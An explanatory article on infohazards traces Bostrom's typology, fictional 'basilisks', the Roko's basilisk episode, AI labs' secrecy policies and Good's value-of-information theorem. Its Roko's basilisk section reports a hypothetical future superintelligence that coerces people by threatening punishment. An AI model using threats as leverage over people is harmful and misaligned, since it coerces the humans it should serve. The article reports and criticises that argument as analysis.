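# Infohazards: information that harms the person who knows it, and information that is risky because it speeds up research

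## What is an infohazard?

An information hazard, or infohazard, is a risk that comes from the spread of true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in a paper that he had in draft by 2009 and published in 2011. People who work on biological risks and on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) now use it both for information that harms the person who knows it and for information that is risky because it speeds up research.

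Suppose you are most of the way through a detective novel, and a friend is about to tell you who the murderer is. You would rather not hear it, because although the information is true and free, it would ruin the last hundred pages. The harm would happen as soon as you heard the answer, and it would affect only you. You would be no worse off if a thousand other readers learned the ending.

Now suppose the friend works at an AI company and has found, but not published, a way to train a model with a tenth of the usual number of chips. If you work in the field, knowing the method would be useful to you and would do you no harm. But if many people learned it, more organizations could afford to build powerful systems, and those that already build them could build stronger ones with the chips they own. Any dangers from such systems would then arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare.

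Savings on that scale do happen, but they take a couple of years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in algorithmic efficiency at about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s (a data-center chip made by Nvidia) to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates, three from training and one from the cost of running finished models, and got roughly two and a half times a year, with a range from one and a half to seven and a half. The findings behind these gains can be simple. Two that Tadepalli mentions, both from 2022, are removing duplicated text from the web pages used for training and better balancing a model's size against the amount of data it trains on.

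The novel's ending is an example of *knower-harming information*, which is true information that leaves the person who learns it worse off by their own standards. The training method is an example of *research-accelerating information*, which is useful to those who learn it but risky for others because it speeds up the development of a dangerous technology.

Discussions of the training method use some terms from AI research and economics. Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems able to do more; Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, contrasts it with safety research, which makes models less likely to cause harm. Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AI reaches some level or, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, until it has truly transformative effects on the world. The phrase "shorter timelines" can refer to a change in the forecast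 or in the date itself. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) meant that their forecast had moved when they wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines "got slightly shorter", whereas a discovery that "shortens timelines" makes AI reach that level sooner. An externality is a harm or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who takes it. Gan applies the idea to racing AI companies, each of which gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. Learning the ending of the novel is different, because the harm falls on the reader who learns it.

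### Bostrom's definition and its limits

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and that information "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Some information, such as the ending of a novel, causes harm by itself. A blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon doesn't harm the person who reads it, but it enables a malicious reader to hurt other people. Information of this second kind is *misuse-enabling*. The training method fits the definition less neatly because its users may not intend any harm, but the definition also covers agents who cause harm unintentionally.

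Bostrom deliberately limited information hazards to true information, so misinformation does not count. A patient who falsely believes that a carcinogenic drug is safe may die as a result, but Bostrom left such cases out because he thought the dangers of falsehood were mostly obvious. A command is not an information hazard either. A dictator who orders an invasion does harm by speaking, but the harm does not come from anyone learning a fact.

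His definition requires only a risk of harm. A paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can therefore be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe, as the research group Convergence Analysis points out in an explainer of the concept. The group suggests the term "potential information hazard" for cases where nobody has a specific reason to expect trouble, so that "information hazard" does not cover all biological research.

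A finding can be an information hazard in Bostrom's sense and still do enough good that its discoverer should publish it immediately. Bostrom expressly declined to weigh the hazards in his catalogue against the benefits of knowledge. His examples include medical and agricultural advances that reduce infant mortality, which carry some risk of overpopulation and resulting effects on conflict and the environment. Hardly anyone would want to go without these advances, and Bostrom did not suggest it.

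The community wiki page *Information Hazards*, by Bloom and Alex_Altair on a forum for AI alignment research, applies the short form "infohazard" to the information itself, whereas Bostrom applied his term to the risk. The difference matters because a risk depends on who learns something and when, but calling a fact a hazard can make it seem permanently dangerous. The page's examples, a recipe for cold fusion in a garage and an idea that causes great mental harm to people, roughly match the two senses above. Official usage is also broad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes information hazards as "information that may be harmful to share", and lists them among the reasons why the effect of AI on biological and chemical risks is hard to assess. Researchers often measure how much an AI system helps with a similar but harmless procedure, such as culturing low-risk bacteria,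 and infer how much it would help with a dangerous one.

Information can also be hazardous to only one party. Bostrom's example is a criminal in hiding, whom the police may arrest if somebody tells them where he is. The arrest may be a good thing, in which case Bostrom would not call the possibility a risk, but it is still an information hazard for the criminal. One therefore has to ask whom a piece of information could harm. A leak of the training method could harm at least two parties. The company that found it would lose a trade secret, which Bostrom calls an intellectual property hazard, and the public would face the risk that powerful AI comes sooner. These are separate reasons for secrecy, and a company protecting its trade secret will not always be thinking about the risk to the public.

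### How information travels

Bostrom classified information hazards both by how the information passes between people and by the harm it does. He distinguished six modes of transfer. The most familiar is the *data hazard*, in which specific details are dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In an *idea hazard*, a general idea is dangerous even without the details. For example, someone with the right training and equipment may be able to work out how to build a bomb once they have the idea of using nuclear fission. Merely showing that something is possible can also be dangerous, because others learn that the effort is likely to succeed.

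An *attention hazard* is the risk that drawing attention to information will help someone do harm, even if the information is already public. There are countless ways of doing harm, so anyone who points out the most promising ones shortens an adversary's search. Bostrom's example is a public debate that focuses on defending against viral attacks, from which an adversary could infer that viruses are a good place to look for weapons. He added that clumsy attempts to suppress information can also draw attention to it. *Spycatcher*, which he describes as a rather dull book, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

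The remaining modes are subtler. In a *template hazard*, people copy a pattern, often without noticing, as when a child imitates a bad role model or a firm imitates how a competitor is organized. A *signaling hazard* comes from what an act reveals about the person who performs it. Serious academics may avoid a topic that attracts crackpots because working on it would make them look like crackpots too, which can leave an important subject unstudied. An *evocation hazard* comes from how something is described, since a vivid description can stir up states of mind that a dry account of the same event would not.

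This first sorting does not separate the novel from the training method. The method could leak as data (the code), as an idea (one sentence describing the trick), or through attention, if the company merely reveals that training has become ten times cheaper and competitors start looking for the reason. A novel's ending can also leak in full or through a hint. The two differ in who gets hurt and how.

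### Harms to the person who knows

Bostrom sorts infohazards by effect into six groups and names more than two dozen types. In several of these types, knowing the information leaves a person worse off.

The *spoiler hazard* is the purest case of information that harms the person who knows it. Some enjoyment depends on suspense, and learning the outcome early destroys it. Bostrom's father would sometimes miss an important soccer match because of work, plan to watch the repeat, and carefully avoid all news until then. Bostrom's grandfather, who had seen the match live, could not help dropping hints, and Bostrom's father would guess who had won.

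A *disappointment hazard* is the risk that bad news will make us unhappy. Bostrom imagines a mother on her deathbed whose only son has been killed at war. A letter with the news is on its way. If it arrives before she dies, she will spend her last days in despair instead of dying in peace. Its timing matters because she has a real chance of never finding out. When a person is bound to learn of a misfortune eventually, hearing of it today changes little, because the disappointment would have come anyway.

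Bostrom did not conclude that the mother is better off not knowing. She may need to change her will, and according to some moral theories, a person's life goes worse if she is mistaken about what matters most to her, even if she feels content. The news only has to be bad for her in one respect to count as a disappointment hazard. Calling it knower-harming in the full sense also requires a judgment about what she would want, and different mothers would presumably judge differently.

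*Temptation hazards* harm people through weakness of will. For example, a vivid description of a fine Bordeaux can harm a recovering alcoholic who is trying not to think about wine, even though the description is true. A person with perfect self-control could read it safely.

In a *knowing-too-much hazard*, the harm comes from other people who learn what someone knows. Stalin's second wife, Nadezhda Alliluyeva, was found dead in 1932, apparently by suicide, and the authorities attributed her death to appendicitis. Two doctors refused to sign the false death certificate. A court later sentenced them to death in an allegedly unrelated case, and they were executed. The doctors were in danger because the regime knew they had learned the truth, not because the knowledge itself was harmful. A doctor who learned the truth but concealed knowing it would have been safe.

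These four types work through different mechanisms, and Bostrom's table has no single heading for information that harms the person who knows it. He puts spoilers and disappointments under "risks to valuable states and activities", temptation under "risks of irrationality and error", and knowing too much under "adversarial risks". Convergence Analysis later defined the class as hazards that threaten only the person who knows the information and result directly from knowing it. Decision theory contains a proof that free information cannot be expected to hurt an ideally rational person who is deciding alone, so each of the four types must violate one of the proof's assumptions.

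### Harms that reach everyone else

In two other types, the person who learns the information may benefit greatly from it. An *enemy hazard* is the risk that an adversary obtains information and becomes a greater threat to us. A burglar who knows when we will be home is one example, but Bostrom's main concern was military research. A country that develops a weapon also produces knowledge about it. An enemy can steal the plans or copy the weapon after seeing it used, and the country may then face its own invention in the next war. Bostrom suggested that the United States might hold back from developing electromagnetic pulse weapons because it relies on electronics more than its adversaries do and would suffer more if everyone had them.

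The last category in the paper is the *development hazard*. Progress in a field of knowledge gives people new technological, organizational or economic capabilities, and these can have bad consequences regardless of who is competing with whom. Bostrom counts a new technology as a development hazard if it is dangerous because it is likely to cause a severe accident or because all sorts of people could abuse it, and as an enemy or competitiveness hazard if it is dangerous because it would strengthen a particular rival relative to us. He admits that the boundary is vague and that one technology can pose both kinds of hazard.

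Nuclear physics was his leading case, and it shows why the boundary is vague. Many of the physicists had entered the field for the joy of discovery, and the earlier work on quantum and particle physics that made the bomb possible had no military aim. Many of those who joined the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the bomb, did so because they feared that an enemy, Hitler, would get it first. Richard Feynman later thought that he had been right to join for that reason, but wrong not to reconsider once it was clear that Germany could be defeated without the bomb. By then the original enemy was no longer a reason to build it, but the knowledge remained for any state to use.

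In the same part of the paper, Bostrom named AI as a technology that might one day surpass biological intelligence and become extremely powerful. His summary table lists an "artificial intelligence hazard" among the risks from information technology systems, but he says in the text that, apart from special cases, such hazards do not belong there. He says AI enters his scheme in the same ways as any other potentially dangerous technology. On that reading, findings that help people build a clever and dangerous program may be information hazards, but the program itself is not one merely because it is clever and dangerous. The cheaper training method is therefore a development hazard in Bostrom's terms.

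### The technology tree

Bostrom also discusses the risk of speeding up research in the paper's discussion of enemies. He considers a country that is far ahead of all others in military technology and faces no serious threat. More research might not make this country safer, because secrets leak, and they may leak faster the further ahead it is. Weapons may come in generations, with no country able to keep its designs secret for more than about one generation beyond what the enemy already has. In that case, faster invention would move both countries more quickly up what Bostrom calls the military technology tree without lengthening the lead, possibly to levels at which wars become more destructive.

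Suppose the leading country in an arms race develops a new generation of weapons every ten years, and its rival is always one generation behind. After thirty years, the leader has the third generation and the rival has the second. If the leader had worked twice as fast, it would have the sixth and the rival would have the fifth. The lead would still be one generation, but it would have shrunk from ten years to five. Both countries would also have weapons that they would otherwise not have had for another thirty years.

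Bostrom argued that a country already far superior in conventional arms may act against its own interests by inventing the fission bomb long before its enemies could have. The same applies to the fusion bomb if the country's superiority in fission bombs was secure. The case for restraint is stronger if the technology can only be improved so far, because the others catch up once the leader runs out of improvements. A leader who wants to stay ahead for as long as possible should therefore advance at the slowest pace that keeps an acceptable lead.

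This argument depends on discoveries leaking to other countries. A country that could keep its discoveries secret, or produce them in a steady enough stream, would have good reason to continue, and Bostrom makes this point about leaders who rely on staying a few steps ahead. A country that is behind also has reason to hurry. The harm is that everyone reaches a more dangerous level of technology sooner, which is also the worry about the cheaper training method. The argument does not require the new weapons to favor the enemy, a possibility Bostrom explicitly sets aside.

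Both senses of the word were therefore present from the start. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2009), a draft of the same paper, already has the definition and the passage about the technology tree. It also opens with a line from Ecclesiastes about the person who knows, "he that increaseth knowledge increaseth sorrow". The 2011 version dropped the epigraph but kept the examples of the spoilers and the deathbed. People only began to treat one half of the catalogue as the whole in later usage.

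### Bostrom's two responses

Bostrom thought the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, because ignorance has its own dangers and societies may well invest too little in knowledge even after accounting for every hazard. Someone who fears a spoiler can easily avoid it by not reading reviews, but Bostrom's closing discussion is mostly about science and technology, where one person's restraint is not enough to avoid the hazard. He sketched two attitudes there but did not choose between them or recommend a policy.

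One response is to take the hazards seriously and give up the unconditional admiration for truth that universities profess. People would then think harder about which areas of knowledge to promote, which to leave alone, and which perhaps even to impede. Since scholars tend to believe their own field deserves support, outsiders would have to take part in these decisions, and the public might have more say over the direction of research.

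The other is to stay committed to free inquiry. People who take this view can accept that true information is often harmful, as long as they hold that the pursuit of knowledge has done great good on balance and that attempts to steer it are dangerous in themselves. They have some historical support. Bostrom noted that policies of restriction have often served special interests, and he quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that insiders in a culture of secrecy get their power from access to secrets and so have a motive to see danger in publication.

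Bostrom pointed out that even the uncompromising version of this second attitude has a downside, and that its best justification may be another type of information hazard. He calls it a *norm hazard*, the risk that information will upset the shared expectations that a useful social norm depends on. If scholars and journalists see one another making convenient exceptions to the rule of seeking and reporting the truth, they may stop following it themselves.

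## How did the word come to mean two different things?

Bostrom's definition covered both kinds of harm, but many people who use the word have never read his paper. Some learned it from horror fiction and an internet scandal in 2010, where the information endangered the person who knew it. Others learned it at work in biology or AI research, where the information was useful to the person who knew it but dangerous to everyone else. The two groups overlapped. At a research institute in California, one leading member used the word for ideas that hurt whoever thinks about them, and another used it for technological secrets.

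### Deadly images in fiction

Stories about information that kills are much older than the word. SF Encyclopedia's *Basilisks* lists many examples, including an 1889 story by Ambrose Bierce about a text that kills its readers. In Piers Anthony's novel *Macroscope* (1969), a broadcast from deep space begins as a lesson in symbolic logic and builds up to concepts that destroy only the minds intelligent enough to follow them.

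The British writer David Langford gave this kind of information its usual name in fiction, "basilisk", after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. The name comes from his short story "BLIT", published in the science fiction magazine *Interzone* in 1988. Langford told the science fiction magazine *Lightspeed* that the story grew out of wondering about images that the software of human vision cannot process.

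In the story, a terrorist named Robbo sprays such an image, the Parrot, on walls. He wears goggles that break up his view so that he never sees it whole. The police catch him, and four officers die when they look at his stencil. Nobody can examine the evidence and live, so Robbo expects only a fine for graffiti. But he has seen the Parrot in fragments many times, and in his cell his mind begins to put them together, which kills him even though he isn't looking at the image.

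The ending of "BLIT" shows that remembering the Parrot is as bad as seeing it, because the pattern does its damage once the brain has worked it out. In this respect the Parrot is more like a spoiler than a poison. Unlike a spoiler, which harms only people who wanted the suspense, it harms anyone with a normal brain.

Other novelists took up the idea. Langford lists some of the borrowings on his website, Ansible, including the "Langford Mind-Erasing Fractal Basilisk" in Greg Egan's *Permutation City*. Langford wrote three more stories in the series, one of them a mock FAQ that the journal *Nature* printed in 1999.

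Since 2008, contributors to a collaborative fiction site have written about the SCP Foundation, an imaginary secret organization that captures paranormal objects and hides them from the public. Their stories often feature information that harms whoever perceives or learns it. One page has a "Berryman-Langford memetic kill agent", which is supposed to kill anyone who opens a restricted file without permission. It is named after Langford and Berryman, the AI researcher whose name is also given to the images in "BLIT". A reader who knew stories like these before encountering the word "infohazard" would expect it to mean something that hurts the person who reads it.

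### Roko's basilisk

LessWrong is an online forum founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). On July 23, 2010, a forum member called Roko argued in a post that a benevolent future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would want to have existed sooner. It might therefore commit itself to punishing people who had known about the dangers facing humanity and had not given everything they could to help. Such a threat could influence only people who had thought of it, so reading the argument supposedly exposed the reader to the punishment.

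Roko meant this as a reason not to build an AI that reasoned this way. According to the Alignment Forum wiki page *Roko's basilisk*, other members mostly rejected the argument. Once the AI existed, punishing people for their past decisions would use resources without changing what they did, so the AI would have no reason to carry out the threat. Some theories of rational choice do allow an agent to keep a promise or carry out a threat that is no longer useful, and Roko was drawing on one that Yudkowsky had proposed. Even under those theories, the threat would work only if the human and the AI knew a great deal about each other. Yudkowsky later wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed like this even if they tried.

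At the time, though, Yudkowsky was furious. In a comment partly in capital letters, he called Roko an idiot, wrote that it takes real cleverness to come up with "a genuinely dangerous thought", and announced that he was banning the post. Roko had reported that the idea gave someone at the Singularity Institute terrible nightmares, and Yudkowsky said he did not want anyone else to have them. He also did not want people to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give the blackmailers a motive, though he doubted that anyone knew the necessary detail. He then deleted the post and its comments, and banned the subject from the forum for about five years.

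Both reasons concerned harm to readers. The first applied whether or not the argument was correct, since a bad argument can also cause nightmares.

Another page titled *Roko's basilisk*, on a wiki hostile to LessWrong, gives some details of how the name arose. A commenter on the original post pointed out its similarity to the image in "BLIT". People called the post "the Forbidden Post" for some months, and in early 2011 another member was the first to write "Roko's basilisk".

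In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit that as far as he knew the basilisk did not work, and that he had been following what he thought was the obvious procedure for "Potential Infohazards". In a longer explanation there, which others were quoting by October 2015, he said that he had yelled at Roko "very foolishly" and had never thought the original scenario was right. He worried that the post was close to a large class of similar ideas, and that some unknown variant might survive the objections. He called these ideas "pure infohazards" because he thought none of them could benefit anyone. He compared posting one to painting basilisks on walls, as the villains do in Langford's story.

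Yudkowsky's account departs from Bostrom's definition, which covers only true information, because he thought Roko's argument was false. He applied the word because a repaired version might turn out to be true, and he wrote that the probability of this hardly mattered when there was nothing to gain from reading the argument. This reasoning makes sense for an idea with no possible benefit, but not for a discovery in AI or biology, which somebody wants to use.

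Yudkowsky's ban backfired. Other websites took up the topic, and because LessWrong members could not discuss it on their own forum, outsiders concluded from the deletion that members believed the argument. In 2014 *Slate* called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Alignment Forum found no evidence of widespread belief apart from the moderation itself, and quotes the longtime member Gwern, who said that only a few people took the basilisk very seriously. Still, the publicity gave "infohazard" a famous example in which the hazard was an idea that people would be better off not thinking about.

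### From pathogens to AI research

People who worked on biological risks were meanwhile using Bostrom's term for something quite different. In January 2018, scientists published a paper on making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and critics asked why a journal had printed it. That October, the biologist Kevin Esvelt published "Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards" in *PLOS Pathogens*. In May 2019, Gregory Lewis and four colleagues, including Anders Sandberg, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, published "Information Hazards in Biotechnology" in *Risk Analysis*.

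The biologists were using Bostrom's term in its broad sense, mostly for information that could help someone do harm. Instructions for assembling a poxvirus don't hurt a virologist who reads them, but they could help another reader who wants to start an epidemic.

MIRI had similar concerns about its own research, though not mainly about malicious readers. It worked on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organization unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because the release was likely to help safety in a specific way.

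Soares described the work as "deconfusion", which meant finding concepts precise enough for researchers to think clearly about alignment. He could imagine the new concepts resembling interval arithmetic, which calculates with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number. This keeps errors within known limits but does not make computers faster, so anyone who discovered it could publish it without speeding up AI. He could also imagine them resembling probability theory, which cannot by itself identify a cat in a photograph but was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. In that case, publishing MIRI's results might help people build more powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe.

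Soares thought nobody could tell in advance which of the two a given insight would resemble, because the ideas that follow from it might take five or ten years to appear. He therefore favored caution and possibly very long delays. He granted that secrecy would matter less if the deep learning of 2018 was already close to producing human-level AI, because a new theory would have little time to influence it. But MIRI staff disagreed about how close it was, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if AI arrived soon.

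Soares had other reasons for secrecy besides the fear of speeding up AI. He thought that MIRI's half-finished ideas were of little use to outsiders, and that explaining them took time away from research. He and other researchers had also noticed themselves flinching away from new ideas because they had not yet worked out whether the ideas could help people build more powerful systems. When they held closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room, they reported thinking more freely. Secrecy let them discuss an idea with colleagues first and judge its dangers later, before releasing it widely. Soares acknowledged that it would also make it harder for outside researchers working on the same problems to collaborate with MIRI.

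In his summary of these reasons, Soares used the term "capabilities insights" rather than "infohazards". The press did not use the word "infohazards" either. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described MIRI as the first prominent AI research organization to stop publishing all its findings openly, and explained that MIRI feared helping others toward an unchecked superintelligent machine. Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, told Axios that the step was useful if only because others could learn from its consequences. OpenAI had already said in its charter that it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns.

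People inside MIRI do seem to have used the word for such findings. Jessica Taylor, who had worked there, recalled that Soares frequently used "infohazard" for potentially dangerous technological secrets, though she had no reason to think anyone at the organization would be worse off for knowing them. She was answering the objection that information which benefits one person and harms another is just a secret, and she pointed out that Bostrom's definition includes secrets. Her single recollection is undated, so it cannot settle whether this usage came before the 2018 policy, but it clearly describes the second sense of the word. Yudkowsky, at the same institute, had used the word for ideas that could only harm the brains that held them.

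### Calls for a policy

In February 2020, Convergence Analysis complained in *What are information hazards?* that people often used the term without defining it, that some misused it, and that many had not read Bostrom's 34-page paper. Two weeks earlier, the blogger eukaryote had proposed a separate name for information that harms the person who hears it.

The word was also becoming more common. LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, which opens with Bostrom's definition, lists nine posts from before 2020 and thirteen from 2020 alone. The count is only a rough guide, because members add posts by hand and may have missed older ones.

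Ten years after the deletion of Roko's post, LessWrong's moderators had other kinds of danger to consider. In March 2020, someone asked Ben Pace, who helped run the site, whether he should delete a post criticizing the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's response to the coronavirus. The possible harm was to the public during an emergency. In his answer, *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong’s Infohazard Policies*, Pace set aside other areas where the site had to deal with infohazards and secrecy, such as AI capabilities and bioweapons, neither of which is an idea that hurts the person thinking about it.

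In September 2020 the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy published "Needed: AI infohazard policy". She argued that if AI is dangerous, research into AI may be too, including research meant to make it safer, because a result about alignment sometimes turns out to be a result about capabilities. She wanted guidelines on which results to publish and what to do with the rest, and she did not think each researcher should have to work this out alone.

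In the discussion under her post, Kosoy wrote that she wanted to withhold results from the wider AI community, not from the general public. One participant had objected that alignment researchers would be unwise to draw up rules on secrecy without consulting the wider field of machine learning, whose work the rules would affect. Kosoy replied that she wanted guidelines for her own research and for colleagues who shared her concerns. She did not expect the wider AI community to accept them, because it did not share her assumptions about the risk.

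In the basilisk case, Yudkowsky said he deleted Roko's post to protect its readers, whereas Kosoy wanted to keep results away from AI researchers because they would understand and use them. Anyone who took "infohazard" to mean information that harms the person who knows it would have trouble seeing why the most expert readers were the main worry, or why it was fine for Kosoy to know the results herself.

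On July 15, 2022, LessWrong published a post by Yudkowsky titled "Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info". The rival term "exfohazard" dates from the same year. On July 29 the AI safety startup Conjecture published its "Internal Infohazard Policy", which sorted the company's projects into secret, private and public ones. Conjecture called the word "underspecified" and wrote that people used it both for information that directly harms the hearer, who would rather not have heard it, and for information that makes collective destruction more likely if it spreads or reaches the wrong people.

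Conjecture then adopted the second meaning and narrowed it to information that would "accelerate AGI timelines", meaning that it would hasten the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what humans can do. The company explicitly excluded information that would only damage its reputation. Like Soares and Kosoy, it worried that its own alignment work might accidentally reveal ways to make AI systems more capable. Such discoveries would not harm the employees who made them, but they would be valuable to competitors.

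Conjecture knew of the objection to the word. It thanked both Kosoy and Yudkowsky for comments on the document, but still kept "infohazard" in the title two weeks after Yudkowsky's post. It may have judged that a definition on the first page was enough for readers who would have to follow the policy, but that definition does little to help people who encounter the word elsewhere.

Others followed one usage or the other. In November 2022 Roman Leventov asked on LessWrong for the "current best infohazard policy for AGI (safety) research", using the word in Conjecture's sense. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, has described a formal infohazard review in which it weighs the safety benefit of a release against the risk of speeding up AI. Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, used the newer word, calling basically all ideas and research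 about AI "potentially exfohazardous" on the grounds that far more people, with far more money, were working to build superintelligence than to make it safe.

Sometimes readers can't tell which sense a writer means. In October 2024 a LessWrong member asked, in the title of a post, how to find other people who had come across the same potential infohazard "without spoiling it to the public". The infohazard could equally be a disturbing thought that would upset readers or a discovery that a hostile reader could exploit.

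### Usage in 2025 and 2026

Both senses were still in use in 2025. That February, the YouTube channel Rational Animations released "Can Knowledge Hurt You? The Dangers of Infohazards (and Exfohazards)" for a general audience. In their script, Liu and Writer (a pseudonym) used "infohazard" as the umbrella term and divided infohazards into three kinds, following a 2020 lecture by Sandberg. Direct hazards inherently harm the knower, like the joke in a Monty Python sketch that makes people laugh themselves to death. The second kind spoils a state of mind the knower wants to keep, such as not knowing how a book ends. The third kind, exfohazards, enables people to cause harm more generally, through malice or incompetence.

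Liu and Writer's example from AI is knowledge that makes it easier to build an uncontrolled system. This knowledge is dangerous because someone might then build such a system before anyone has learned how to align it. Kosoy and Conjecture had the same worry about speed. Liu and Writer group this knowledge with corporate trade secrets and military plans. Viewers therefore learn a separate word for harm to others, but not one that distinguishes a discovery that speeds up research from a plan that an enemy could exploit.

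Reference works also tend to include both senses. As of April 2025, the Alignment Forum's general page on information hazards still paired Bostrom's definition with one example of each. The forum's separate page on the basilisk similarly distinguishes hazards to society, such as specifications for dangerous technologies, from hazards to individuals, such as triggers for anxiety disorders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* used the broad sense and applied it to misuse, much as the biologists had in 2018 and 2019.

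The older idea has continued in fiction. "Plaything", a 2025 episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, has a basilisk that takes over human brains as well as computers. SF Encyclopedia's entry on such images, updated in March 2025, defines the theme as pure information that works as a weapon against the mind or body. The SCP site was still active in 2026 and had versions in fifteen languages besides English.

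These examples are too few and too varied to show which sense is becoming more common. LessWrong's index doesn't help much either, because it lists only four posts from 2025, and only one of them, the transcript of the Rational Animations video, has "infohazard" in its title.

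## When is someone worse off for knowing a true fact?

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that an ideally rational person who decides alone can never expect to lose by learning something true for free. Real people sometimes do lose, for reasons the proof's assumptions rule out. Some people care whether they know the fact at all. Others can't trust themselves to use it well, or face someone else who will treat them differently once they know it.

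### Good's theorem

Suppose the probability of rain today is 0.4. Taking an umbrella is worth 6 to you in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 on a dry day, when your hands are free, and 0 on a wet one. Without a forecast, leaving it is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, the same as taking it, so 6 is the best you can do. With a perfect forecast, you take the umbrella only when it is going to rain. Your average is then 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 10 = 8.4, so the forecast is worth 2.4 to you.

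A less accurate forecast still helps. If it is right four times out of five on both wet and dry days, you do best to follow it, and your average is 7.44. But the probability that it predicts a dry day and it rains is 0.08. If you would otherwise have carried the umbrella, you would have been better off that day without the forecast. Good's theorem allows for such days because it concerns only what you can expect before you see the forecast.

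Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the general proof. A person has to choose one of several acts, A₁, A₂ and so on. Exactly one of several hypotheses, H₁, H₂ and so on, is true, but she does not know which. P(Hᵢ) is the probability she gives to Hᵢ, and the utility uᵢⱼ is how much she values the result of act Aⱼ if Hᵢ is true. She can also make a free observation, such as checking the forecast, with possible outcomes E₁, E₂ and so on. P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) is the probability she gives to Hᵢ after seeing Eₖ. In the formulas, Σ means adding up over all values of the small letter beside it, and maxⱼ means taking the figure for the best act.

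If she chooses without looking, she can expect

maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

If she looks first and then picks the best act for what she saw, she can expect

Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) uᵢⱼ

To compare the two, start with the second. P(Eₖ) times P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) is the probability that Eₖ occurs and Hᵢ is true, and so is P(Hᵢ) times P(Eₖ | Hᵢ). Swapping one for the other gives

Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

Now take the first formula. Whichever hypothesis is true, one of the outcomes must occur, so the values of P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) add up to 1. Multiplying by them and adding up changes nothing, and the first formula becomes

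maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

The two expressions now differ only in whether she picks the best act separately for each outcome or picks one act for all of them. Picking separately can't be worse, because she can still pick the same act every time. Looking first is therefore strictly better unless a single act is best whatever she sees, in which case the two expressions are equal.

Taking the umbrella contributes 2.4 from rainy days and 3.6 from dry ones, while leaving it contributes 0 and 6. A perfect forecast lets a person choose the better act for each kind of weather, which gives 2.4 + 6 = 8.4. Without the forecast, either act gives a total of 6.

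Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A bettor can work out a horse's chances from the name of its jockey alone, or from everything she knows about the race. Each probability is correct relative to its own evidence, so Ayer asked what makes the second one better. Good answered that she can expect to do at least as well by acting on the second. He also counted looking up something you already have on record as an observation, so the theorem gives a reason not to ignore your own files. Torsell describes similar earlier results in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper on repeated bets by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and a 1954 proof by Leonard Savage.

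Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, restated the proof in a discussion of infohazards. She used the term "self-infohazard" for a case in which a person's own knowledge lowers their utility. The theorem implies that an ideal agent acting alone never has reason to expect one.

### Caring about what you know

In the proof, utility depends on what the person does and what the world is like, but not on whether she knows what the world is like. Suppose knowing the weather in advance lowered your utility by 3, perhaps because you enjoy being surprised by it. The perfect forecast would then give you 8.4 − 3 = 5.4, which is less than the 6 you can get without it. You would be better off without the forecast whenever knowing the weather lowered your utility by more than 2.4.

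Few people feel that way about rain, but many do about the ending of a novel. You probably have no decision that depends on who the murderer is, so even a slight loss of suspense makes it better not to know. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only information you lose nothing by learning, so even a perfectly rational reader who enjoyed suspense would avoid spoilers.

Bad news is often both distressing and useful. A letter telling a dying mother that her son has been killed brings her despair, but also a chance to change her will. Bostrom distinguishes this distress from a less obvious harm. If well-being consists in getting what you want, then anyone who simply wants not to know something is worse off for learning it, even if it never upsets them. His examples include details about our friends' bowels and what happens in our parents' bedrooms. He also mentions Nietzsche's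 warning that too much history can sap a person's zest for life, a harm that no single fact causes.

Taylor was not convinced that these cases are harmful overall. She pointed out that Bostrom spends much of his time thinking about nuclear war and hostile AI, which suggests that he would rather have disappointing information than not. A commenter replied that there may be even more disappointing facts that he avoids, consciously or not. That is possible but hard to check. People's choices when they are offered information are better evidence, and many people refuse some kinds of medical information.

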